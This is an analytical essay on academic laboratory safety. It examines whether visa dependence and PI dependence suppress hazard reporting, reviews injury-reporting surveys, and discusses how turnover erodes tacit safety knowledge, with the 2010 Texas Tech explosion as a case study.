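*How Restricted Is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (Hunt and Xie, 2019) used a large American survey of college graduates to compare how often people change jobs by choice. Temporary work visa holders did so about as often as similar natives, but they moved unusually often just after receiving permanent residence, which suggests that waiting for it had reduced their mobility by about 20%. This counts against the idea that skilled visa holders can't leave a bad employer. It is weaker evidence about postdocs, because the study covers graduates in all kinds of jobs, and a software engineer has far more employers to choose from than a specialist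 in one family of catalysts. Changing jobs also differs from complaining, because a postdoc who quietly leaves for a safer group escapes the hazard without getting it fixed.

The most relevant research is on a much more vulnerable group. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021) examines Secure Communities, a federal programme that raised the risk of deportation and was introduced county by county. After it reached a county, workplaces with Hispanic workers generated fewer complaints to safety regulators and had more injuries. Grittner and Johnson think employers spent less on safety once workers became less willing to complain. Because the programme started at different times in different counties, this is good evidence that fear of deportation can suppress hazard reports and that people get hurt as a result. However, many of the workers affected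 probably had no legal status or had relatives without it, whereas a J-1 postdoc is in the country lawfully and has an international office to call. The effect in laboratories is probably in the same direction but smaller.

Surveys find that students fear repercussions for speaking up, but they don't show how much of that fear comes from visas. In Nature's 2019 poll of more than 6,000 doctoral students, described in *PhDs: the tortuous truth* (Woolston, 2019), 21% reported experiencing bullying, and 57% of those felt unable to discuss it without personal repercussions. The respondents chose to take part, and reporting bullying is different from reporting a safety hazard. The answers also don't separate fear of losing a visa from fear of losing a reference letter, which citizens need too.

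Unions think the visa matters a good deal. After a court ruling in September 2026, the higher-education arm of the United Auto Workers, which represents many graduate researchers, said people can't do good research while "living in fear" of losing a visa overnight (*Judge Blocks DHS Rule Limiting Foreign Students To Four-Year Stays*, News India Times, 2026). The union was campaigning against the government at the time, and it described a fear of officials, not supervisors.

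### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The ruling concerned a DHS regulation, published in July 2026, that would have ended open-ended stays for students and exchange visitors. F-1 and J-1 holders would have had at most four years before applying for an extension. Since the median American science doctorate takes 5.6 years, most foreign doctoral students would have had to apply partway through. DHS could have refused at its discretion, and Mondaq's *Court Postpones DHS Fixed-Term Admission Rule For F, J, And I Nonimmigrants* notes that students could not have appealed within the department. The regulation would also have barred most graduate students from transferring except in special circumstances. This restriction would have increased dependence on a supervisor most directly, because foreign students can now leave a supervisor by transferring.

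National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods* reports that Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV, of the federal court in Massachusetts, blocked the rule the day before it was due to start and struck it down on 16 November 2026. The open-ended system therefore remains, though the government could still appeal. Saylor worried that officials could use discretionary renewals to punish people whose research they disliked, according to Higher Ed Dive's *DHS’ 4-year cap on student visa stays struck down by federal judge*.

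New University's *Courts strike down international students’ stay cap, pause CPT limits* (2026) reports that, a day later, another judge in the same court temporarily blocked federal guidance that had restricted internships during a degree. An internship can matter to a student in conflict with a PI because it is one of the few ways to earn a reference from someone else.

The government currently cannot collect the $100,000 fee on certain new H-1B petitions either. President Trump introduced the fee in September 2025 and later extended it to 21 September 2027. In June 2026 a Massachusetts court struck down the agencies' measures for collecting it, and on 30 September a California judge blocked it, including under the extension, according to Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle*. The government has appealed. The fee was still blocked in early December, according to Legal 500's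 *The 100,000 Dollar H 1B Visa Fee Hurdle* (2026). *US courts block Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee as visa approvals resume* (Kessie, 2026) reports that USCIS intends to resume collection if the government wins.

Even then, most foreign researchers already in American laboratories would be exempt. The fee does not apply to people in the United States who change to an H-1B from another status or extend one they have, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee*. It would fall mainly on universities that recruit from abroad. But a J-1 postdoc could lose the exemption by travelling at the wrong moment, as Legal 500's *Nora Katz Outlines H-1B Fee Considerations For Healthcare Employers* (2026) explains for doctors.

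Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection* reports that DHS has proposed a separate fee of $103,265 on every H-1B petition that counts towards the annual national limit. Universities are exempt from that limit, so a postdoc could still move between them. Most companies are not exempt, so the fee would make it much more expensive for them to hire a postdoc who wanted to get away from academic supervisors altogether.

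The proposal most likely to make H-1B and O-1 researchers cautious would abolish their 60-day grace period after a job ends. DHS published it on 11 September 2026, and NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026) lists 10 November as the deadline for comments. The grace period remains until DHS issues a final rule. DHS argues that a status based on a job should end with the job. Without the grace period, researchers who lost their jobs would be in the country unlawfully the next day, unless another employer had already filed a petition or they had some other right to stay. They might then have to return from abroad on a new petition, and the $100,000 fee, if the courts revive it, could apply to those without an earlier H-1B approval. An H-1B holder would need to arrange another job before they could safely challenge a PI.

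## What do surveys of laboratory safety show?

Several surveys of researchers suggest that many injuries and near misses are never reported to the supervisor or the safety office, and that junior researchers rate safety in their groups lower than PIs do. Fear of the PI probably explains some of the underreporting, but researchers also give other reasons, such as thinking an event was too minor to mention or not knowing that they had to report it.

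### The 2012 international survey

The largest survey dates from 2012. The University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety commissioned it after Sheri Sangji, a young research assistant at UCLA, died of burns from a laboratory fire. Nature's publisher and BioRAFT, a company that sells software for safety compliance, helped to launch it. About 2,400 scientists took part, mostly in the United States and Britain. The organisers emailed almost 100 questions to people who had registered on Nature's website and to research leaders, whom they encouraged to pass the questionnaire on to their groups. The sample was not random, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general.

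Of those people, 86% believed that their laboratory was a safe place to work, according to Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, a reprint of Nature's report. Just under half had suffered an injury, and 30% had witnessed at least one "major" injury, meaning one that needed attention from a medical professional. These answers are compatible, although Nature's report suggests that scientists may have a false sense of security. The most common injuries were minor, such as cuts and needle pricks, and someone who has had only a few of these can reasonably call the laboratory safe.

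Lab News' *Are you safe in your lab?*, an article by BioRAFT's president, reports that 82% of respondents thought they had enough training to minimise the risk of injury, but 40% had received none on the specific hazards they worked with. So at least a fifth thought their training was sufficient even though it hadn't covered those hazards.

### Unreported injuries and near misses

About 26% of the juniors in the 2012 survey had suffered an injury that they did not report to their supervisor or PI. For 15% this had happened once, and for 11% more than once. (The organisers counted undergraduates as juniors, alongside graduate students and postdocs.)

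That 26% is a share of juniors, not of injuries. A student who told the supervisor about nine cuts out of ten counts the same as one who reported none, so the share of injuries that went unreported could be far lower or far higher than 26%. The figure is also a share of all juniors, including those who were never injured. If about half of the juniors had been injured, as in the whole sample, then a little over half of the injured juniors had left at least one injury unreported.

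Juniors reported their colleagues' rule-breaking even less often. According to Lab News, 48% had seen a colleague break a safety rule and had not reported it, while 23% had seen a breach and reported it. About two in three of the juniors who saw a breach therefore did not report it. Fear of the PI is a poor explanation, because the colleague is the person most likely to suffer from such a report. Loyalty to other students probably matters more.

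In *Near Miss and Incident Reporting in a Post-Secondary Institution's Academic Laboratories*, a much smaller survey, Hodgson (2022) asked people at a large Canadian university how many near misses and incidents had occurred in their laboratory in the previous six months, and how many were reported through the university's system. Only 36 people gave usable answers, half of them students. Ten said near misses had occurred but nobody had officially reported any, and four said the same of incidents.

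Only thirteen of the 36 people said that their laboratory had had an incident, and those four are 31% of the thirteen. Hodgson instead counts them out of all 36, and treats the result as a sign that 11% of incidents went unreported. Even the 31% is a rough guide, since a student may not know what a colleague has reported. Hodgson also had to discard five replies that said no incidents had occurred but several had been reported.

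Ménard and Trant (2020) state in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* that 25–38% of laboratory personnel have had an accident or injury that went unreported. They cite three works for this range: a survey of undergraduates in chemistry courses, an analysis of injury data from Iowa State University, and a study of job insecurity and accident reporting in two countries. The range is therefore weak evidence about doctoral students and postdocs.

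The most recent figure comes from *From Survey to Action* (Raju, Utrecht and colleagues, 2026), which analysed anonymous answers from 245 laboratory workers at the University of Cincinnati. Of these workers, 68% said that their laboratory documented near misses. The paper presents this as 68% of laboratories, but several respondents may work in the same laboratory. The figure also does not measure how complete the records are, since a laboratory that documents near misses may still leave most of them unrecorded.

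### Reasons for keeping quiet

The most direct evidence about motives comes from a Canadian pilot survey, published in 2021, of 104 students and postdocs in chemistry-related fields. It used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. Of the respondents, 56.7% had experienced a laboratory accident, and about two-thirds of those had experienced more than one. Most accidents happened on a weekday afternoon with other lab members present.

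About 70% of people who had an accident told several people about it, and 81% were at least somewhat satisfied with their decision to report. If PIs often punished people for reporting, fewer would presumably be satisfied. But researchers who expected a bad reaction may have kept quiet, so those who reported may mostly have approachable PIs.

Of the researchers who did not report their accidents, some thought the accident was not severe, some worried about what others would think of them, and some blamed themselves. Others did not know that they had to report it, or how. Only the worry about judgment is clearly a kind of fear, and a student may care more about labmates' opinions than the PI's. Self-blame is closer to embarrassment. Lack of knowledge has little to do with fear, and it seems to be common, since 11 of the 36 people in Hodgson's survey had not known that they were supposed to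 report incidents and near misses.

Low severity is harder to classify as a reason for not reporting. A student in a friendly group may not mention a small cut because it really doesn't matter, but a student who expects the PI to be annoyed may give the same reason. The cost–benefit account of silence predicts that minor events will go unreported most often, but that is likely even when students don't fear the PI's reaction. Comparing researchers who depend heavily on one PI with researchers who don't, such as postdocs on personal fellowships, would help, but none of these surveys appears to have done so.

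People may also misjudge or disguise their own motives. "It wasn't serious" is a more comfortable answer than "I was afraid of my supervisor", even on an anonymous form. An economist's method called a discrete choice experiment partly avoids this problem. People choose between hypothetical situations that differ in several ways at once, and researchers work out from the pattern of choices how much each feature matters. The method assumes that the appeal of an option is

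U = V + ε

where V is the part that the listed features explain and ε covers everything else. People choose the option with the higher U. If they choose options with a certain feature more often, that feature must add to V.

Wirth, Foreman and colleagues (2020), in *Two discrete choice experiments on laboratory safety decisions and practices*, used this method with 123 employees of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). One scenario concerned whether to report a spill of a hazardous agent. The questions varied the severity of the risk, the likelihood that others would detect the spill, the effort of reporting it, and whether the outcome for the reporter would be positive or negative. Severity influenced the choices most, but possible negative consequences, effort and the chance of detection also affected them.

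This is some of the better evidence that fear discourages reports, because participants didn't have to say they were afraid. It also suggests that fear is not the main influence, at least for these employees. But the ranking of influences depends partly on the study's design, in which severity had five levels, from none to critical, and the outcome was only positive or negative. A clearer threat, such as losing a reference, might have had more influence. The study also left out students, contractors and temporary workers, who have the most to fear.

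Wirth and colleagues cite a 1995 review by Sewell to support the claim that laboratory workers failed to report infections because they feared reprisal and stigma. An infection may reveal a mistake by the infected person, so even here fear of the employer is hard to separate from shame.

### The question about reprisal

In 2014, the University of Maryland invited its research community to take an anonymous *Research Safety Survey*, which 81 PIs and 143 other researchers completed. Among the researchers, 87% agreed that they could "report or address unsafe conditions without fear of reprisal", and 84% felt comfortable reporting safety issues even if it cost money or delayed research.

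At most 13% of these researchers therefore feared reprisal, and the true share is probably smaller because that figure includes people who neither agreed nor disagreed. This is evidence against the idea that most junior researchers work in fear of their PI. But it could still mean that one person in a group of eight is afraid to speak up, and that person may be the one working with a faulty valve.

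The result is harder to interpret because the full statement, in the University of Maryland's *Research Safety Results by Expectation*, combines reporting unsafe conditions with addressing them. A student who replaces a cracked hose without telling anyone could honestly agree with the statement while being afraid to report an unsafe condition.

The response rate is a bigger problem, because only an estimated 4–7% of the university's laboratory researchers took part. If those who feared reprisal were half as likely to answer as everyone else, a result of 13% would mean a true share of about 23%. If they were twice as likely to answer, because they wanted to complain, the true share would be about 7%. The university's 7% margin of error allows only for chance, not for differences between the people who answered and those who didn't.

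### Differences between juniors and seniors

Junior respondents gave less favourable answers than senior ones in both the 2012 and Maryland surveys. The table combines figures from Scientific American, Lab News and the University of Maryland.

| Statement | Survey | Juniors | Seniors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People work alone in the laboratory every day | 2012 | about 40% | 26% | 14 |
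| Safety is paramount and comes before all other laboratory priorities | 2012 | 12% | 36% | 24 |
| Appropriate safety measures are in place | 2012 | 69% | 94% | 25 |
| The PI has set clear rules for working alone | Maryland | 50% | 81% | 31 |
| The PI gives feedback on safety performance | Maryland | 45% | 75% | 30 |
| The PI enforces the laboratory's safety rules | Maryland | 69% | 91% | 22 |
| Members can report or address unsafe conditions without fear of reprisal | Maryland | 87% | 96% | 9 |
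| Members can report safety issues even at a cost in money or time | Maryland | 84% | 93% | 9 |

In Maryland, PIs and researchers disagreed much more about what the PI does than about whether lab members can speak up. This suggests that PIs who are absent or unclear are a more widespread problem than PIs who frighten people. Half of the Maryland PIs spent less than two hours a day in the laboratory, while 58% of the researchers spent six hours or more. A PI may also remember announcing a rule about working alone two years ago, but a student who joined last autumn has never heard of it.

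Juniors are probably more accurate than seniors on questions of fact, such as how often people work alone, because they spend more time in the laboratory. In the 2012 survey, juniors averaged 40 hours a week there, against 22 for seniors. Neither group is clearly right on questions of opinion. For example, a PI may reject dangerous ideas before anyone else hears of them, and a student who has never seen the PI turn down an experiment on safety grounds may conclude that safety comes second.

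Some of the differences may also arise because juniors and seniors work in different places. The seniors in the 2012 survey included professors, industrial researchers and company chief executives, while the juniors were students and postdocs. The Maryland respondents all worked in one research community, but their answers were anonymous, so nobody could compare a PI's answers with those of the PI's own group. A survey that allowed this comparison could show whether PIs misjudge their own laboratories.

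The difference was smaller in the Cincinnati survey, but in the same direction. Faculty were more likely than graduate students to call their laboratory safe, though 96% of all respondents did so and only ten people disagreed. Yet about half (52%) described their laboratory's work as moderate or high risk. Raju and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may have grown used to the danger. A laboratory that does high-risk work can also be safe if it takes good precautions.

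The Cincinnati survey also found that graduate students reported better safety practices than staff on some measures. Among graduate students, 91% said that their laboratory used SOPs, compared with 69% of staff, and 81% said that they had received training specific to their laboratory when they started, compared with 54% of staff. These differences may partly reflect where staff work and when they began, since someone hired twenty years ago may have started before such training was usual. The SOP question was about the laboratory as a whole, so the answers don't show that students follow written procedures more carefully. Only seven postdocs responded to the survey.

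If senior researchers view their laboratories more favorably than junior researchers do, surveys of PIs alone will tend to give favorable results. For *Toward Improved Safety Culture in Academic and Industrial Chemical Laboratories* (2022), Ezenwa, Talpade and colleagues sent a questionnaire to about 150 PIs in chemistry and chemical engineering at five American universities and received 31 responses. Around 90% of respondents said they had standard operating procedures for potentially hazardous activities, and around 85% said their group regularly discussed safety at meetings. Only about half knew of a departmental database of safety incidents. The answer about the database is more informative, because PIs had little reason to understate their knowledge, and a PI who doesn't know of a database is unlikely to tell students to use it.

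### Do attentive PIs have safer laboratories?

The strongest association in any of these surveys is between the PI's behaviour and the number of injuries. Schröder, Huang and colleagues (2015) analysed the American answers to the 2012 survey, from 991 people in academic laboratories, 133 in government and 120 in private industry. Among academic juniors who said their PI did not actively support safety, 72% had witnessed or suffered three or more major injuries, compared with 36% of those whose PI actively checked that people worked safely. These figures appear in UCLA's summary of the research, *Survey results link role of principal investigators to lab safety*.

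The percentages look too high to describe all academic juniors. In the full international survey, only 30% of respondents had witnessed even one major injury. American university laboratories would have to be far more dangerous than the others for at least 36% of their juniors to have seen or suffered three. The analysis may have included only people who had already seen or suffered some injury. If so, the difference between attentive and inattentive PIs could still be real, but it would be wrong to conclude that nearly three-quarters of students with an inattentive PI experience three major injuries.

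Schröder herself said that the relationship was "not necessarily causal", and the size of the group could explain much of it. People in a large group witness more injuries simply because there are more colleagues who can get hurt, and the PI of a large group has less time to check on each of them. Suppose that every researcher has a 5% chance of a major injury each year, whatever the PI does, and that everyone in a group learns of every injury. Over four years, a group of 19 people will have an average of 3.8 major injuries and a group of 11 will have 2.2. If injuries happen independently, the chance of at least three is

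P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

where m is the average number. This gives 73% for the large group and 38% for the small one. The numbers are invented, but they nearly reproduce the reported gap in a world where the PI's attention has no effect at all.

Injuries can also change how people see the PI. A student who has watched three colleagues need a doctor may decide that the PI doesn't care about safety, even if the PI checks on it as often as other PIs do. The same person reports both the injuries and the PI's behaviour, so an unhappy student may also remember both as worse than they were. Other factors, such as how hazardous the research is, could hide a real benefit from a PI's attention to safety. PIs who work with explosives probably pay more attention to safety than PIs who work with fruit flies, but their groups may still have more injuries.

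It remains quite likely that PIs' attention helps prevent injuries. Researchers with involved PIs were also more likely to wear required protective equipment, which could plausibly reduce injuries. Schröder added that a laboratory supervisor who actively monitors safety can sometimes have the same effect as the PI. At a 2018 conference, she reported that PIs had no effect on how risky researchers thought their work was (Bechtold, 2018, *What Affects Researchers’ Risk Perception in Academic Labs?*). Age, experience and safety training made no difference either. If attentive PIs do prevent injuries, they may do it by checking what people wear and how they work, without making them more aware of danger.

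None of this measures dependence. An attentive PI controls a student's pay, thesis and references just as much as an inattentive one, so a group can be highly dependent on its PI and still comparatively safe. The finding supports closer supervision more than greater independence for junior researchers.

Comparisons with other employers also suggest that dependence is only part of the explanation. Ménard and Trant cite these figures from a study by Schröder and colleagues.

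| Practice | Academic | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently wear a laboratory coat | 66% | 73% | 87% |
| Consistently wear eye protection | 61% | 76% | 83% |
| Assess risk | 18% | 36% | 43% |

Industrial researchers also depend on an employer for pay and can be fired for displeasing a manager, yet they reported safer habits. They could be safer because of stricter enforcement, more permanent staff, or having a boss who doesn't also decide whether they graduate. The sample of 120 industrial researchers is too small, and too likely to consist of people interested in safety, to tell these explanations apart.

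The law may also affect how scientists assess risk, since British regulators require risk assessments. In the 2012 survey, almost two-thirds of British scientists used their organisation's approved form to assess risk, compared with a quarter of Americans. More than half of the Americans assessed risk "informally". Dependence on supervisors doesn't explain this difference, because British students also need references from their supervisors. The survey did not test whether using the forms reduces accidents.

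### What nobody has checked

The results from Nature, BioRAFT's president, Schröder and colleagues, and the 2018 conference all come from the same 2012 survey, so they aren't independent, and an unrepresentative sample would affect all four. Recruitment probably missed some of the most relevant people. A PI who ignored safety was unlikely to forward a long questionnaire about it, so students in that PI's group were less likely to take part unless they had registered with Nature themselves. However, people with a recent injury had more reason than most to finish the questionnaire. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

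Ménard and Trant criticise the whole field for relying on self-reports. Respondents know that they ought to wear goggles, and may exaggerate how often they do, even to themselves. Observing goggle use in the laboratory would give a more accurate figure, but Ménard and Trant found no study that had done so. Anonymity reduces the temptation to look good, and Raju and colleagues also avoided questions that invited people to praise their own conduct, but they had no incident logs or training records to compare with the answers.

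The lack of such comparisons matters especially for attitudes. Surveys repeatedly find that researchers value safety. In a Canadian study described by Ménard and Trant, Ayi and Hon surveyed 56 people in chemistry and biology laboratories. Of these, 88% said safety was a high priority in their laboratories, but 27% never assessed risks before an experiment and only 40% wore protective equipment at all times. Ménard and Trant concluded that no study had established whether people with better attitudes work more safely or have fewer accidents. Schröder and colleagues did link the PI's behaviour to injuries, but they relied on the same respondents' memories for both.

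Checking survey answers would require a reliable count of accidents, and Ménard and Trant found that nobody had compiled one for academic laboratories. Canada collects official reports of exposures to dangerous microbes and toxins, as in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2023*, but these leave out solvent fires and electric shocks.

Without a complete count, a university cannot tell whether a rise in reports reflects more injuries or better reporting. Suppose that a department has 50 injuries a year and its members report 10 of them. If a new head persuades people to report 30, the official figure triples, although nobody is any less safe. If injuries also halve to 25 and people report 15 of them, the official figure still rises by 50%.

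## How does turnover erode practical safety knowledge?

A laboratory that keeps no record of its accidents depends on people remembering them, and most of those people leave within a few years. Turnover, the rate at which members leave and others replace them, could therefore make a group less safe even if everyone in it is careful and nobody fears the PI. How much knowledge the group loses depends on what the departing members know and whether anyone could have written it down.

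### Know-how that isn't on paper

Tacit knowledge is unwritten practical know-how that people pass on by demonstration and shared work. Collins (2001), a sociologist who studies experimental scientists, credits the idea to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. Some of this knowledge would be easy to write down, such as "this valve sticks" on a label, but nobody has bothered, while some is much harder to put into words, such as how a fitting feels just before the thread strips. *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* (Collins and Evans) uses the term more strictly, for knowledge that scientists do not state explicitly and that others can gain only through social interaction.

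Experience can help a chemist prevent a runaway reaction. Many reactions give off heat, and as a rule of thumb they double in speed for every 10°C of warming. The flask loses heat only in proportion to the temperature difference between the mixture and its surroundings, so past a certain point the reaction makes heat faster than the flask can lose it, and the mixture may boil over or explode. A written procedure can give a maximum temperature, but a chemist who has run the reaction thirty times may also notice when the mixture shows too little activity, because the reagent is building up without reacting and could soon react all at once. A newcomer who sees the same thing may add more reagent.

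*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), the best-known study of tacit knowledge in science, examined how laboratories tried to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser announced by a Canadian defence laboratory in 1970. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with them.

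Even visiting a laboratory with a working laser was often not enough to learn how to build one. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run and gave up. A Canadian scientist could tell only from experience that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought unimportant. Other details mattered less than the instructions implied. One laboratory could not machine the electrodes to the precise curve it thought necessary, but another succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and a third with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

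Second-hand advice also failed. *Changing Order* (1985), in a passage quoted on the web page *Collins*, reports that no scientist managed to build the laser with help from a "middle man". A student who has watched a dangerous procedure but never done it may be an equally poor teacher.

Scientists left some of the information out of their papers on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article shows that you have done something but never contains enough information for others to do it. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but the laboratory that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors. The study therefore shows that ordinary scientific papers were inadequate, but it does not establish that thorough instructions would also have been inadequate.

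The loss of safety knowledge is harder to notice than the loss of technical knowledge, because an experiment can keep working without a safety precaution. Someone who builds a faulty copy of a laser soon finds out, because it produces no beam. At the University of Hawaii, Thea Ekins-Coward filled a gas tank that had no earth connection eleven times before it exploded.

### How fast a group forgets

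Consider a group of ten researchers who each stay for exactly five years and arrive at regular intervals, so that two leave every year. All ten see a solvent fire. After t years, the number of witnesses still in the group is

W = N × (1 − t/T)

where N is the size of the group and T is the length of each stay. The formula applies until t reaches T, when the last witness leaves.

| Years since the fire | Witnesses left, five-year stays | Witnesses left, twenty-year stays |
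|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 or 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 or 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 or 8 |

Real departures are less regular, which helps somewhat. If everyone were equally likely to leave at any moment and stayed five years on average, three or four witnesses would probably remain after five years. The PI usually stays much longer than the students, but may have been in an office when the fire started and know only what people said afterwards.

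Witnesses can also tell newcomers what happened, but the newcomers cannot know what was left out. If each handover keeps 80% of the detail, 51% remains after three handovers and 33% after five. Where fourth-year students train first-years, a handover happens about every three years, so the fifth comes about twelve years after the first.

The result depends heavily on each newcomer having only one teacher. If each learned from two people who knew the same things but left out different details at random, each handover would preserve 96% of the knowledge, and about 82% would remain after five. A group may therefore forget slowly if it loses one person at a time, but it could forget a great deal if three senior students leave in the same summer. The 80% figure is invented, and no one has measured the actual rate in laboratories.

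### Shipyards, aircraft factories and ambulances

Economists have tried to measure a similar loss in companies, which they call organisational forgetting. It means that a firm's past experience becomes less useful to it over time. The classic example is the American shipyards of the Second World War, which Argote, Beckman and Epple studied in 1990. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) went back to the original records in the National Archives and accounted for changes in what the yards were building. He found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had reported, and possibly none.

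Aircraft makers also seem to have retained knowledge well. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem?* describes economists' research on the costs of building two airliners, the MD-80 and the Lockheed L-1011, around the time of a strike. Costs rose slightly just before and after the strike, then quickly returned to normal. The economists think supervisors and managers kept the knowledge in the firm by working on the production line while the usual workers were away. A PI could also preserve a research group's knowledge, but only by spending enough time at the bench.

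The best evidence that departures themselves cause forgetting comes from ambulance crews. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used Mississippi's records of about 613,000 ambulance runs to injured people between 1991 and 2005. They could follow individual paramedics, which earlier researchers could not do with data on whole firms. Dispatchers also send whichever crew is near and free, so experienced paramedics can't choose the easy cases.

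David and Brachet measured performance by the time from the call to arrival at the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. They treated a paramedic's experience as a stock that fades and that new runs top up:

E(t) = λ × E(t − 1) + φ(t)

Here E(t) is experience at the end of a three-month period, φ(t) is the number of runs during that period, and λ is the share of earlier experience that still helps. A separately estimated share, γ, applies to people who had left the company.

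David and Brachet estimated λ at 0.77 and γ at 0.37, meaning that after three months a company retained 77% of the past experience of a paramedic who stayed, but only 37% of that of one who left. Compounded over a year, these shares fall to about 35% and 2%. They attributed about 62% of all forgetting to turnover and the rest to the fading skills of people who stayed.

Other results in the same study give less support to the turnover explanation. When David and Brachet compared each area with itself over time, they found no clear effect of a company's hiring and departure rates on how quickly patients reached hospital. They also could not show that a new paramedic's recent runs helped the company less than a veteran's. Turnover seems to have hurt performance mainly because departing paramedics took their earlier experience with them.

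This effect probably has the same direction in laboratories, but the rate David and Brachet found doesn't apply. They measured speed, which earlier research they cite found to fade faster than accuracy. Their paramedics also averaged 18 injury calls every three months, so new experience quickly replaced what was lost. Serious laboratory accidents are rare, and a group that loses the only people who have seen one may go many years before its members learn from another.

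People who stay can forget too. Each extra day since a paramedic's last injury call made the next one take about a second longer. A chemist who handles a dangerous reagent twice a year may similarly get out of practice.

### More beginners

Turnover also means that more of the group are beginners at any one time. Across workplaces generally, injury rates tend to be highest in the first months of a job and to fall with experience. New workers are also often younger and may get the worst tasks, so inexperience explains only part of this pattern.

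Shorter stays would raise the injury rate even if every departing member left perfect instructions, because more of the group would be beginners. If people in their first year are three times as likely to be hurt as everyone else, a group with five-year stays has one-fifth of its members in their first year and an average injury rate 1.4 times that of experienced members. With twenty-year stays, one-twentieth are in their first year and the average is 1.1 times. The injury rate is therefore about 27% higher with five-year stays than with twenty-year stays. The threefold risk is an assumption, but shorter stays would raise the injury rate if beginners faced any extra risk at all.

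An experienced laboratory member can also be a beginner at a particular task. Research projects change often enough that a student may be new to the main hazard of their work several times during one doctorate.

### The Texas Tech explosion

On 7 January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University was stirring a compound when it detonated. He lost three fingers and suffered burns to his hands and face and an injury to one eye. He was in his fifth year of graduate study but had worked with explosives for only about a year. The fullest account is *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, by the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

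The research was part of a programme to detect explosives, funded by the Department of Homeland Security, and included making new compounds that might be explosive. The student, Preston Brown, had no formal training in such work and prepared by reading the literature on similar compounds. The two PIs had limited the amount anyone could make to 100 milligrams. They told some of the students and assumed that senior students would tell newer ones.

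None of the students the Chemical Safety Board interviewed said they knew of a strict 100-milligram limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", by which they meant 200 to 300 milligrams. But Kemsley (2010) reported in *Texas Tech Lessons* that the students' adviser, Louisa Hope-Weeks, had told them to make no more than 100 milligrams. Both accounts could be honest, since a PI may remember giving a number while a student remembers only that the amount should be small. Nobody could check what the students had been told because there was no written record.

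About a month before the explosion, Brown and a first-year student he was mentoring began to make a compound related to nickel hydrazine perchlorate, in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They needed more than one small batch for all their tests. Dropping a hammer on the compound from various heights, for example, used 15 to 20 milligrams each time. They also worried that separate batches might differ. So they decided to make a single batch of about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. They did not ask the PIs, and no written rule required them to.

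The students had found that small amounts didn't ignite or explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, a common solvent. They assumed that larger amounts would behave the same way, but no one had tested this. Brown saw clumps in the product, put about half of it in a mortar with hexane, and gently broke up the clumps with a pestle. He was wearing goggles, but he took them off and walked away, then came back without them to stir the compound "one more time".

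### Two earlier warnings

About three years earlier, the same research groups had two incidents whose lessons could have prevented the explosion. In one, a student's reaction began to give off nitrogen with loud bangs. Another student advised her to take it out of its ice bath. The bangs got worse, and she ran. People concluded that a student should stay nearby to inform the emergency services. The Chemical Safety Board thought they should also have asked why nobody had assessed the reaction's dangers beforehand, and why the student had turned to a fellow student for advice.

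In the other event, a student mixed up units and made 30 grams of a known explosive. This came out at a group meeting, when the PI asked how much there was. The PI immediately divided it into smaller, less dangerous amounts. Nobody told anyone outside the research groups. Students who joined the groups later, or who were elsewhere at the time, could easily have missed the story, and some told investigators they learned of the earlier incidents only after the 2010 explosion.

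But Brown, the person who most needed the warning, had not left, and neither had the PIs. He saw the exchange between the PI and the student with the 30 grams, and three years later he helped make a 10-gram batch. The board does not explain what he took from the earlier event. He may have thought that the mistake was the mixed-up units, or that his own compound was safe because it was wet.

The PIs' supervision made this easier to miss. Their weekly meetings dealt mainly with results, and students decided for themselves when an experiment had changed enough to need advice. Laboratory notebooks were little help because they had no dates and did not always give the amounts of chemicals used.

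After the explosion, outside experts recommended a limit of 500 milligrams for every laboratory in the programme, based on Navy guidelines that this amount could cause injury but not permanent injury. The Texas Tech PIs set a limit of 50 milligrams for their own laboratories, and this time a university committee recorded it. The university later changed its safety plan so that staff could add lessons from accidents and near misses, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*.

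### When departures help

Turnover can also end bad safety habits, which longer stays would preserve along with people's skills. At Texas Tech, students and PIs decided for themselves whether an experiment called for goggles, and senior lab members passed that habit on more successfully than they passed on the 100-milligram limit. At UCLA, a postdoc gave guidance on a dangerous reagent without having followed the manufacturer's instructions himself.

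Newcomers may also bring better habits from elsewhere. In Hawaii, Ekins-Coward brought up the danger of an explosion within weeks of arriving, while her colleagues had grown used to the gases.

Turnover may remove good habits faster than bad ones. A shortcut saves time every day, so a newcomer who sees one will probably copy it, and one who doesn't may invent it. A precaution takes time and seldom produces a visible benefit. If, to use invented numbers again, students keep 95% of the shortcuts and 80% of the precautions at each handover, then after five handovers the group retains 77% of the shortcuts and only 33% of the precautions. A difference in this direction is plausible, and it would make a group less safe over time even if every member meant to teach the next one properly.

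New arrivals can correct this drift only if others listen to them. A first-year student who asks why nobody wears goggles and gets a shrug may conclude that goggles are unnecessary, while a new PI who asks the same question would probably change the lab's practice.

### Missing people or missing records?

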